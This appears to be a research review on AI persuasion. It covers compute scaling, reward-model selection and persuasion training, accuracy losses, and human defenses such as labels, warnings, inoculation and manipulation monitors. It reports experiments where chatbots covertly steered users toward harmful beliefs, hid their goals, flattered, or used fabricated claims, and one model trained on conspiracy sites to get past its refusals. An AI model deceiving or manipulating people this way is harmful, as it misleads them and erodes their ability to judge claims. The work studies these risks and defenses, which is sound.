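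At 1.59 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, doubling the effect from 10.6 to 21.2 points would require about 6.7 tenfold increases, or about 4.6 million times as much compute. If compute grew tenfold every two years, this would take about 13 years. But the estimate is very sensitive to the slope of the trend. Across the slope's 95% interval, the required increase in compute ranges from about 95,000-fold to 8 billion-fold.

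Scale was a poor predictor of persuasiveness among commercial models, which companies train in different and mostly secret ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat GPT-4.5 by 1.3 percentage points and Grok-3 by 2.7 points, although both are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points, more than the projected gain from a hundred times as much compute. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. The company may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive, in which case a routine update can greatly increase persuasiveness by accident.

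### Why bigger models gained less in single messages

An earlier experiment on written messages gave more reason to expect a plateau. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages about American policy issues, written by 24 models, in an experiment with 25,982 Americans. A message from a model of average size shifted readers' views by 5.8 percentage points. A model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best available.

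Larger models were more persuasive mainly because small ones often wrote incoherently or strayed from the topic. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The best models already had perfect scores for coherence and staying on topic, so they could not improve on either measure. Longer messages, simpler language and emotional or moral wording did not reliably predict persuasion.

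The 2024 version described the trend as logarithmic, with a gain of 1.26 percentage points each time the number of parameters grew by a factor of about 2.7. That is 2.9 points for a tenfold increase, which is hardly a plateau. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), concluded more cautiously that larger models "may not much increase" the persuasiveness of such messages. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, the best-fitting curve implies a gain of less than 1 point for the tenfold increase from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters. Predictions about models larger than those in the experiment therefore depend heavily on the choice of curve.

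A 200-word message also leaves a good writer little room to improve. In a conversation, a more capable model can answer more objections and supply more relevant facts, so scale may increase persuasiveness more in conversations than in single messages. The two studies cannot establish this, because they measured model size differently and covered different issues in different countries.

### Training a model to persuade

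The reward model in the *Science* study scores possible replies during a conversation. To build it, the researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with a record of how much each person's opinion changed. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict this change from the conversation so far. In new conversations, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

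This method changes which replies people see without changing the model that writes them. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 to 9 percentage points. That made Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was far larger and more expensive. Anyone can download Llama, and many models of this size run on a laptop, so a persuader can work without a leading AI company's permission or safeguards.

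Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts resembled each other. This fits the formula for picking the best message, in which the gain is proportional to the spread in the messages' true effects. The reward model also chose only among drafts that followed the same strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues expect better results if it could choose between strategies.

The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this added only 0.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Those conversations may have succeeded largely because the participants were open-minded, and a model cannot reproduce that by copying the persuader's words.

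*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) found almost the opposite. In the study, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Some read neutral texts, while others read personalized ones by GPT-4 or by one of three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained the first version on conspiracy websites because the model had refused instructions to be persuasive. The second version added training to imitate persuasive arguments, and the third added training on pairs of arguments, one more persuasive than the other.

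Imitation increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained version, while learning from pairs added a negligible 0.03. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Learning from pairs changes the model, whereas a reward model filters its drafts. The pairs also came from the same collection of arguments the model had just imitated, so they may have contained little new information. A model just trained on conspiracy websites also had more to gain from good examples than an ordinary chatbot.

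The October study is also weaker evidence because the researchers did not preregister it and the results depended on what people thought beforehand. Its finding that GPT-4 was no more persuasive than neutral text also conflicts with most other research. But the study suggests that nobody yet has a training method that works reliably across models and settings.

### Facts, and what they cost in accuracy

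Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight instructions for the AI. Telling it to present facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 pp, while simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible produced 8.3 pp. The next-best instruction added 1.4 pp. Telling it to fit arguments to the listener's moral values, or to ask about the listener's views before arguing, worked worse than the simple instruction. These techniques may still work when humans use them, since people may find sympathy less convincing from an AI.

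Across the eight instructions the researchers compared, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effects, and for 75% among commercial models. AI's later lead over elite debaters also seems to have come from supplying more information faster.

Personal information helped much less, and no method of using it added more than 1 pp. In one method, the AI received the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The small gain is evidence that knowing someone's reasons does not by itself make an AI much more persuasive, at least on policy issues. However, the comparison may understate the value of knowing those reasons, because an AI without this information could still learn them during the conversation.

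Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81% were more accurate than not. But most of the changes that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the open models, and imitation raised it by about 5 points but did little for persuasion.

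False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracies more likely arose because a model pushed to make many claims runs out of accurate ones. If so, an honest persuader could keep most of the advantage by looking up facts, as long as enough facts support its side.

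To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, training and instructions. These had an average effect of 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for a typical combination. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was about 26 points. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. These figures describe what the technology available by May 2025 could do with effort.

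### Why persuasion might come early

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes argues that persuasion is easier for an AI to learn than running a company or a military campaign, because a conversation takes minutes or hours rather than months of planning. Even if the training reward depends on what the target thinks several days later, the AI has to plan only one conversation. It can begin by imitating skilled humans, then use the target's replies as an early sign of whether it is succeeding.

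Feedback of this kind is also affordable. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 5 million hours of talking to an AI and reporting their opinions. That is 30 million ten-minute conversations, over 500 times the 56,283 used to train the reward model in the *Science* study. At the same rate, those 56,283 conversations would have cost less than $200,000, which many political campaigns could afford.

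More data would help the reward model select better replies, but only from those the persuader drafts. To benefit fully from 30 million conversations, a developer would have to change the persuader itself, and the evidence on how to do that is mixed. No published experiment has used close to that many conversations.

Plenty of money would be available for such an attempt. Barnes put spending on digital advertising at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and guessed that propaganda receives tens of billions. She also expected entertainment companies to pay for attractive, realistic AI characters even if nobody wanted them for persuasion.

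Barnes guessed that much of persuasion consists of standard tactics, stylish language and faked empathy, which AI could learn without careful reasoning. The *Science* study supports her conclusion but suggests a different reason. Recalling relevant facts worked best, and language models could do that well long before they could carry out long plans.

### Why it might come late

Immediate feedback on a conversation is easy to collect, but measuring its lasting effect takes many more people. About 40% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained after a month, and measuring an effect 40% as large with the same relative precision takes 1 / 0.4², or about 6, times as many people. If half of them ignored the follow-up survey, it would take about 12 times as many. Thirty million conversations would then provide about as much information about lasting effects as 2.4 million provide about immediate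 ones.

That is still more than 40 times as many as the reward model had, so delay may be a bigger obstacle than cost. A developer who waited a month for the results of each round of training could complete only 12 rounds a year. Barnes points out that collecting these results will get easier once people talk to the same AI regularly, because it can check in later conversations whether their opinions have changed.

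Developers can avoid the wait by training persuasive models on AI-simulated people. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) does this because real conversations are expensive to collect and cover few situations. Its training method rewards the persuader when a simulated person agrees or donates and penalizes it if that person later backs out.

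The penalty is a sensible attempt to train for lasting change, but only tests on real people can show whether it works. If the simulated donors back out for different reasons than human donors do, the persuader will learn to address the wrong reasons.

Another objection is that natural selection may have brought human persuasion much closer to its limit than human mathematics. Humans have depended on winning allies and mates for as long as they have lived in groups, but the ability to prove theorems helped few of our ancestors have more children. If so, the best human persuaders will be harder to surpass than the best mathematicians.

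AI solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026, which seems to fit this argument. Another explanation is that a computer can check a proof quickly, while no program can tell whether someone has really changed their mind. If the main obstacle in persuasion is poor feedback, a developer can solve much of it with money and patience, but more feedback will not help much if humans are already near the limit of persuasion.

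The evolutionary argument also applies better to some kinds of persuasion than to others. Our ancestors persuaded people they knew, face to face, using their voice, reputation and shared interests. They did not evolve to produce dozens of facts in seconds, which is how AI beat the debaters. An AI may therefore surpass humans early at typed arguments with strangers and much later, if ever, at leading a group or winning a friend's loyalty.

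### Early compared with what?

Altman predicted that superhuman persuasion would come before superhuman general intelligence, not before every other skill, so the fact that mathematics came first does not refute him. By mid-2026, AI was already better than expert humans at short typed persuasion, and no one had fully automated AI research. His prediction has come true in this narrow sense, but it remains open for negotiation, leadership and long relationships.

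Linch now thinks it somewhat more likely than before that fully automated AI research will arrive before superhuman persuasion. Even then, superhuman persuasion could follow soon, because automated researchers might quickly find better ways to train persuaders. But they would probably improve AI's other abilities too, which would shorten the period in which persuasion is the main danger.

It may be hard to tell whether persuasive ability will come before other AI abilities. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. Tadepalli sees persuasion as a rare chance to test whether progress on tasks with clear answers carries over to tasks without them, since researchers can compare experimental results with real-world events.

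### Would a ceiling matter?

A low ceiling on persuasive ability would limit how much better than humans AI could become, but it would not prevent AI from becoming better. In tic-tac-toe, perfect play is so easy that a supercomputer can only draw against a careful child, while in chess the best programs beat every human. If persuasion is more like tic-tac-toe, an AI could match or slightly exceed the best humans and then stop improving.

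One reason to expect this is that chance and circumstances matter more in persuasion than in chess. Whether someone changes their mind can depend on their mood, their friends and the day's news, and a persuader in a short chat controls none of these.

Suppose one persuader shifts opinion by an average of 10 percentage points and another by 5, and individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. If each talks to one randomly chosen person, the better persuader will produce the larger change only about 57% of the time. That is a small advantage, about the same as a 50-point rating lead in chess. A 400-point lead would give an expected score of 91%.

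But if each persuader talks to 1,000 people, the better one will almost certainly have the larger average effect. Chance therefore limits an AI that must persuade one particular official much more than one trying to shift millions of voters slightly, and it doesn't prevent the average effect from growing. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with human experts, AI's average effect was well above the highest estimate for any individual human, so the best humans in that study were not at the ceiling for typed conversation.

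The way researchers measure attitudes could also create a ceiling. Someone who starts at 90 on a 0–100 scale can rise by only 10 points, however good the argument. In the preprint of the *Science* study, the researchers say they chose the ten issues for their first conversations partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for opinions to move in either direction.

The upper limit of the scale does not seem to explain why the best combinations stopped at 15.9 pp. If participants started at 50 on average, the AI moved them about a third of the 50 points left before full agreement. If those who disagreed started at 25, an effect of 26 pp is also about a third of the 75 points they had left. These starting points are only illustrative, but they show how AI can move opponents by more points without being better at persuading them. Reporting effects both in points and as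 a share of the remaining distance would make this clearer.

Researchers can test directly whether the rating scale is too limited to show further gains. They could choose issues on which most people's initial ratings are low, or use a measure with a wider range, such as how much of their own money people are willing to give. If better models kept scoring higher on these measures after gains on ordinary ratings had stopped, the apparent ceiling would be due to the questionnaire.

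The most important possibility is that people can be persuaded only so much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories that persuasion has hard psychological limits, partly because people judge sources and claims before accepting them (epistemic vigilance). If these theories are right, gains in persuasiveness should shrink as models improve, even on issues where opinions have plenty of room to move.

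So far, the evidence from conversations shows no such slowdown. With compute on a logarithmic scale, a flexible curve predicted persuasiveness no better than a straight line. But only a few of the models were near the frontier, and these differed in their training as well as their size, so the test could easily have missed a slowdown at the highest levels of compute. The 13.9 pp that newer models achieved against human experts doesn't show whether gains are slowing either, because that study used different issues and participants. To find out, researchers would have to test old and new models on the same issues with people from the same population.

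Experiments can disprove a proposed limit more easily than they can establish one. If someone claims that no conversation can move people by more than 20 percentage points on average, one well-run experiment that finds an average effect of 25 points refutes the claim. But if the best AI stays at 16 points for years, that may be as far as people can be moved, or developers may not have found a better method.

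The limit probably also varies by subject. Most people have thought little about most of the 707 positions in the *Science* study, and few hold any that are central to their lives. An AI that moves people 26 points on a housing policy might not move them at all on their religion, and these experiments did not test beliefs that deeply held.

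## Why might human defenses fall behind?

A more persuasive AI would not necessarily have more influence, because people might get better at resisting it. Emails from foreign princes with money to move once fooled many people who would now delete them unread. The claim that defenses will fall behind this time rests on four premises:

1. Persuasive AI will keep improving.
2. People's unaided resistance changes slowly.
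3. Training, rules and protective tools arrive late.
4. An AI persuader can learn from millions of conversations, while each target learns from only a few.

Kokotajlo's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk bases the fourth premise on the speed of feedback. He grants that people have learned to recognize older kinds of propaganda. But he argues that past propagandists learned from slow, noisy feedback, if they learned at all, while an AI tool could learn constantly and from the whole population. He compares persuasion and defense to weapons and armor. The balance between weapons and armor has shifted back and forth over the centuries, so even a large shift toward persuaders need not be permanent.

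Developers can reward a model whenever it changes someone's mind. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model might then learn to get past people's defenses by finding weak points in their epistemic vigilance that even the developers don't understand.

Targets also learn from each other, which the fourth premise leaves out. Someone who loses money to a fake caller tells their family, and a newspaper may warn a million readers. But these warnings work best when the attacks resemble each other. If an AI takes a different approach with every person, one victim's story may not help the next person recognize the attack. Targets also get worse feedback than persuaders. An AI can ask people right away whether they have changed their minds, but someone who accepts a false claim about a tax may never find out it was false.

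### What "outrun" would require

Suppose an AI moves people by 10 percentage points, and a warning halves this to 5. If the AI becomes twice as persuasive, it moves people by 20 points without the warning and 10 with it, the same as before the warning was introduced. A defense that halves the effect cancels only one doubling of persuasive power. Defenders fall behind only if persuasive power doubles more often than they can halve its effect.

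The protection a warning provides also depends on how many people it reaches. If it reaches only half of the targets, the AI's average persuasive effect falls from 10 points to 7.5, and an AI that becomes a third more persuasive brings the average back to 10.

If a defense halves AI's persuasive effect, how long that gain lasts depends on why AI is improving. If the trend in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of 19 models continues, doubling the effect through more computing power alone would take about 13 years. Training models directly to persuade could be much faster, since using a reward model raised one small model's effect by 50% in a single step. If persuasion has a ceiling, defenders would eventually have time to catch up.

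### Epistemic vigilance

In the 2010 paper "Epistemic Vigilance," the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues argue that people evolved to be reasonably good at filtering what they hear. If listening to others had usually harmed people, they would have stopped listening, and human communication would not have lasted. Listeners check whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already know.

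Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed the idea in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He argues that people are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. If he is right, defenses don't have to match every advance in persuasion, because people who can't evaluate a message tend to stick with what they already believe rather than accept it.

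Most mass persuasion has small effects, which fits this theory. Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* cites a review that found propaganda and misinformation had measurable effects of only about 1 or 2 percentage points of the vote. Hitler's speeches also apparently won his party few votes in the places where he gave them.

But a broadcast or a rally can't answer a listener's objections, and most of the cases in Barnes's review involved very little exposure, such as a few minutes of television a week. The small effects may therefore reflect low attention rather than vigilance. In experiments where people do pay attention, AI moves them by 10 points or more in 15 minutes, and they mostly fail to notice which of its claims are inaccurate.

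### Which cues survive AI?

People judge speakers partly by cues that used to be hard to fake, such as effort. A long, thoughtful letter was once evidence that the writer cared, because it took an evening to write. An AI can write one in seconds, so this cue has lost most of its value in text, though visiting someone in person still takes effort.

Fluency is a weaker sign of accuracy than it used to be, because AI can write well about almost anything. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had humans and GPT-5 argue for assigned answers to science and logic questions. The humans often revealed that their answers were false by giving bad explanations, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". They won 65% of arguments when their answer was true and 33% when it was false. GPT-5 won 78% and 63%, respectively. The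 gap between true and false answers looks smaller for GPT-5, but this could be due to chance.

Reputation still works when people can find out who was right. In another of the experiments, students discussed five questions with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was confident about. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each discussion, the AI that had always been right won the fifth argument 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong won 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference could be due to chance.

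People also trust an AI before it has a track record. GPT-5 won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with someone. Trust in AI started high and fell only when feedback exposed its errors. The participants weren't paid for accuracy, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own money.

It is harder to judge whether an AI shares your interests than whether a person does, because the answer depends on who instructs the AI, which you usually can't see. Students who knew that their AI adviser was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following orders to mislead them. Friendliness may even be a misleading cue. When the AI flattered someone in its first message, its odds of winning were about 2.5 times as high, although Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random.

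People used to catch liars in contradictions, because liars have to remember what they have said. Some falsehoods are still hard for an AI to defend. GPT-4.5 had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9. It gave up in 54% of these conversations. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations about other questions. Those questions were easier, but that explains only part of the difference. Over months, an AI with a good memory might contradict itself less than a human liar does. But people could compare their transcripts and discover that it had told them different things.

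### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. This rule seems to do almost nothing to protect users from persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points when the chatbot wasn't labeled as an AI and by 13.1 points when it was prominently labeled. Almost everyone in the unlabeled group already knew they were talking to an AI, so a label would have told them little.

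A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and to hide this goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more in their minds but did not leave the conversation sooner.

Labels don't help much with written messages either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments that raised support for a policy by an average of 9.7 points. Labeling the author as an AI changed that increase by about 0.1 points compared with no label. Earlier results were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which arguments labeled as AI-written were significantly less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human-written.

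Warnings about persuasion work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a one-paragraph warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). It did not significantly lower trust in generative AI as a whole.

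Telling people which side the AI would argue for added no detectable protection. This is encouraging, because a general warning can still help when every target hears different arguments. But both studies measured attitudes right after the conversation, and people may start to ignore a warning they see every day.

Disclosing a persuader's instructions requires the persuader to be honest. A dishonest one can conceal its goal, but doing so can make it less persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that covertly argued about universal basic income for eight weeks moved its users by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

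Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. Those who saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less than those who didn't, but they were about as convinced that they were right and no more willing to make amends. People can enjoy a compliment they know is insincere, so a warning that protects them from a political chatbot may not protect them from an AI companion.

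### Practice against weak arguments

Inoculation aims to build resistance to persuasion before people encounter it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes its two parts as a warning that someone may try to mislead you and a refutation of a weak version of what they will say. Some versions supply the counterarguments, while others ask people to think of their own.

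*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a 2010 meta-analysis that found that inoculation also protects people against arguments it did not cover. This would be useful against an AI that keeps changing its approach. Inoculation is also easy to deliver to many people. In one field experiment, 90-second YouTube ads about manipulation techniques reached about 5.4 million users.

AI can also help people practice resisting misinformation. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Yatani and Hosio (2026) report that arguing with a chatbot built more resistance than just reading the facts. However, the protection is modest and fades fairly quickly without reminders, according to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*. Most inoculation research also concerns fixed messages, which don't adapt when someone resists.

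### Tools that watch the conversation

A second AI could monitor a conversation and point out manipulation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans used a chatbot that secretly steered them toward harmful beliefs, for example by nudging someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. For about half of them, the interface flagged manipulative replies and explained the tactic and the hidden motive. These people moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 for the others.

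This result shows what a nearly perfect monitor could do, because the manipulative chatbot recorded which tactic it was using in each reply and the interface displayed it. An AI classifier that saw only the conversation hardly agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. Telling manipulation from useful information seems as hard for defenders as Dai feared.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor without such inside knowledge. In an experiment with 150 people, chatbots tried to steer users' choices while helping them plan a trip and research a presentation. Warnings during the conversation reduced acceptance of the steered recommendations from 72% to 54%. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect, but with only about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed one.

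Requiring people to write a response to each warning did not help either, perhaps because it made the warnings more annoying. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. The warnings therefore seem to have changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. People can also recognize that an AI is unreliable and still be persuaded by it. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, students rated an AI as unreliable after it had been wrong four times in a row, but it still won 61% of the final arguments.

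The table shows how much more persuasive an AI would have to become to cancel each defense, assuming the defense kept removing the same share of the effect.

| Defense | Study | Reduction in attitude or belief change | AI must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label identifying the chatbot as AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected | No more persuasive |
| General warning about AI persuasion | Orchinik and Rand | 48% | 1.9 times as persuasive |
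| Disclosure of the chatbot's instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 50% | 2 times as persuasive |
| Live flags based on the chatbot's own plan | Smith and colleagues | 78% | 4.6 times as persuasive |

Warnings may protect people less well against a more capable persuader. It could learn to work around them, for example by admitting its bias and then conceding a few points to win back trust.

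### What distrust costs

People can also refuse to engage by closing the window, ignoring a channel that AI has flooded, or listening only to people and institutions they already trust. None of these defenses requires them to recognize manipulation, so an AI can't defeat them just by arguing better.

People who defend themselves by distrusting everything also miss what is true and useful. Suppose an AI adviser gives nine honest pieces of advice for every manipulative one, and a user's distrust halves the influence of all ten. The user loses half the benefit of the nine honest pieces to avoid half the harm of the manipulative one. This is worthwhile only if the manipulative piece does more than nine times as much harm as an honest piece does good.

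An ideal warning would weaken only bad arguments. In *Just the Facts*, belief in conspiracy theories still fell by 9.1 points when Costello and colleagues warned people first. However, the experiment can't rule out that the warning reduced the effect by about 6 points. Suspicion may weaken factual arguments less than one-sided political ones.

Some warnings weaken good arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct misconceptions about economic policy in conversations with 2,144 Americans. A short message saying that the AI was biased against the participant's party made the corrections 28% less effective. Anyone can spread such a message, including a politician who wants the misconception to persist.

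Relying on trusted sources creates a similar problem if everyone trusts different ones. Barnes worries that people who fear manipulation by other groups' AI could limit themselves and their children to content that fits their ideology. Each group would be well defended, but the groups could hardly learn from each other or cooperate. Kokotajlo's essay quotes a commenter who wondered whether most people already live somewhat like this, dismissing clever arguments and judging the speaker by signs of friendship and group loyalty.

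### Can defenders use the same AI?

Any advance in AI can help defenders too. A model that can produce dozens of relevant facts for one side can also produce the facts that a political message leaves out, and an assistant could do this whenever its user reads one. Such defenses would improve along with the persuaders, so protective tools may not have to arrive late.

But the user has to trust the assistant. A successful defensive assistant might pass Barnes's test for a persuasive one, because people would let it filter their news. Whoever controls it could therefore influence its users more easily than any outsider could. The company that runs it might also sell advertising or need a government's goodwill.

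Independent tools reduce this risk. AI Watchdog is separate from the chatbot it monitors and uses a model that anyone can download, so it might eventually run on the user's own computer. But most people can't inspect such a model, and a monitor that makes mistakes can steer them away from accurate information. Users may also come to depend on the monitor. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that these dialogues "build no lasting discernment skills".

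### Does the truth win when both sides argue?

Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that if both sides of an argument use equally good AI, their effects might cancel out. Suppose one AI would move a voter 10 points toward supporting a tax and another would move them 10 points away. If the effects simply add up, the voter ends up where they started. Even if one AI were 20% more persuasive, moving the voter 12 points instead of 10, the net effect would be only 2 points. A superhuman persuader would then have little power over anyone who also listened to an equally capable opponent.

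But many people will hear only one side. Nobody pays for an AI to argue against every product or scam, and a companion chatbot talks to its user in private. Even when opposing arguments do cancel out, a voter who starts with a false belief keeps it.

People end up better informed only if true claims have an advantage over false ones. When Jones and colleagues combined their four experiments, AI won 81% of arguments for true answers and 71% for false ones. This advantage was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their initial answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. It came mostly from people who were confidently right and therefore hard to mislead. But confidence was a poor guide to truth, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

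Each of these conversations had only one persuader. Jones and colleagues cite 2024 research in which more skilled persuaders weakened the truth's advantage when only one side spoke, while debate between two sides strengthened it. This suggests hearing both sides becomes more important as persuaders improve.

Any advantage the truth has in AI debates may come partly from models arguing better for positions they already favor. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when they defended positions they already leaned toward. If developers trained a model to favor a falsehood, it might argue for that falsehood better than for the truth. In the same study, the second speaker had an advantage when the models took turns, so a debate's format can also affect who wins.

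Kokotajlo thinks better persuasion tools could help the truth win but probably won't, because two decades of the internet and big data don't seem to have done so. He makes an exception for areas where people can set the rules of debate. Unlike social media, for instance, a court makes jurors listen to both sides and lets each side challenge the other's evidence.

### Which premises hold up?

The first premise has the best support, at least for the recent past. Until 2025, AI and humans seemed about equally persuasive. By 2026, AI was beating elite debaters, even after Hackenburg and colleagues coached the debaters. It is less certain that the improvement will continue.

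Some evidence supports the third premise. The EU's rule took effect more than a year after Gallegos and colleagues reported that AI labels don't reduce persuasion, although the rule also serves other purposes. But a one-paragraph warning that halves the persuasive effect already exists, and the delay is in getting people to use it.

The fourth premise is right that an AI can collect far more data than any target. It doesn't follow that the AI will use the data to overcome targets who have learned from experience, and no experiment has tested whether it would.

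The second premise is mostly an assumption, since one-off experiments can't show how resistance develops. When Jones and colleagues gave students feedback, the AI that was always wrong won 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. People can learn quickly when someone tells them the right answer, but that rarely happens in politics.

Researchers could test the second and fourth premises together by letting both the AI and the people it talks to learn. The same volunteers would talk to a persuasive AI every month for a year, each time about a new issue, while its developers retrained it on the results. Each month, the AI would also talk to a group of newcomers. Changes in its effect on newcomers would show how much it had improved, and the difference between its effects on newcomers and experienced volunteers would show how much people had learned. If its effect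 on the experienced volunteers kept rising, their defenses would be falling behind.

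## Why has persuasion in experiments not produced large effects outside them?

Anyone can now rent an AI that argues better than champion debaters in a text chat. If it works as well on ordinary voters as on paid volunteers, some campaign or government should have used it successfully by now. Tadepalli looked for such a case two weeks after the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found none, either in the elections or in foreign propaganda.

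Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated ads in the midterms and lost badly. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had won voters over late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. One campaign used a chatbot to text voters, and only 1.7% of them responded.

### What the ad money can show

Tadepalli's spending figure, at least $187 million, comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising. According to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), its researchers follow news reports, search for AI disclaimers and watch for AI visuals. By early September they had found 164 ads costing just under $80 million in total.

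Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that spending on these ads had reached $137 million by mid-October. Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the final total of $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 elections. The true total is probably higher, because more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure and researchers can miss convincing ones.

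Estimates of the Republican share vary a little. Deck puts it at 90% of the ads, Tadepalli at 90% of the spending, and *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) at about 80% of the content by mid-October.

These were mostly ads with AI-made pictures, including deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did. A human may have written the script, and the viewer couldn't reply. AI beat the debaters by supplying dozens of relevant facts in a conversation, which a 30-second video can't do. AI visuals may even make ads less effective. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes research in which consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. So even if the AI ads failed completely, a chatbot might still persuade voters.

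The election result doesn't establish that the AI ads failed, either. Republicans also led in ordinary advertising. In the two weeks to 11 October, advertisers spent $267 million supporting Republican Senate candidates and $196 million supporting Democrats, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). The Republican defeat is therefore no more evidence against AI ads than against ads in general. The party might have lost by more without the ads, and campaigns often spend most where they are in trouble.

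James Talarico, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Texas, was one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). The deepfakes didn't stop him from winning, but we can't tell from one race whether they lost him votes, won him sympathy or had no effect.

### What the polls can show

Tadepalli considers the polling error the most compelling evidence, but it is hard to connect to persuasion. A mid-October poll already counts anyone an ad had won over by then. Researchers had recorded almost three quarters of the $187 million by that point, so the error in the final polls could reflect only the effects of the remaining ads and any delayed effects of earlier ones.

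Election results can also differ from polls without anyone changing their mind. In *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026), the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos mentions late developments and polling mistakes as possible causes. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026), the pollster G. Elliott Morris found that Democrats beat their polls by 3.5 points on average, mainly because pollsters misjudged who would vote.

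In Morris's polls, people who said they would definitely vote favored Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. Among 2024 Trump voters who said they would definitely vote again, 9% planned to vote for Democrats for the House, and about 7% of Trump voters who turned out did so. That small difference is consistent with Republican persuasion, but it is within the margin of error.

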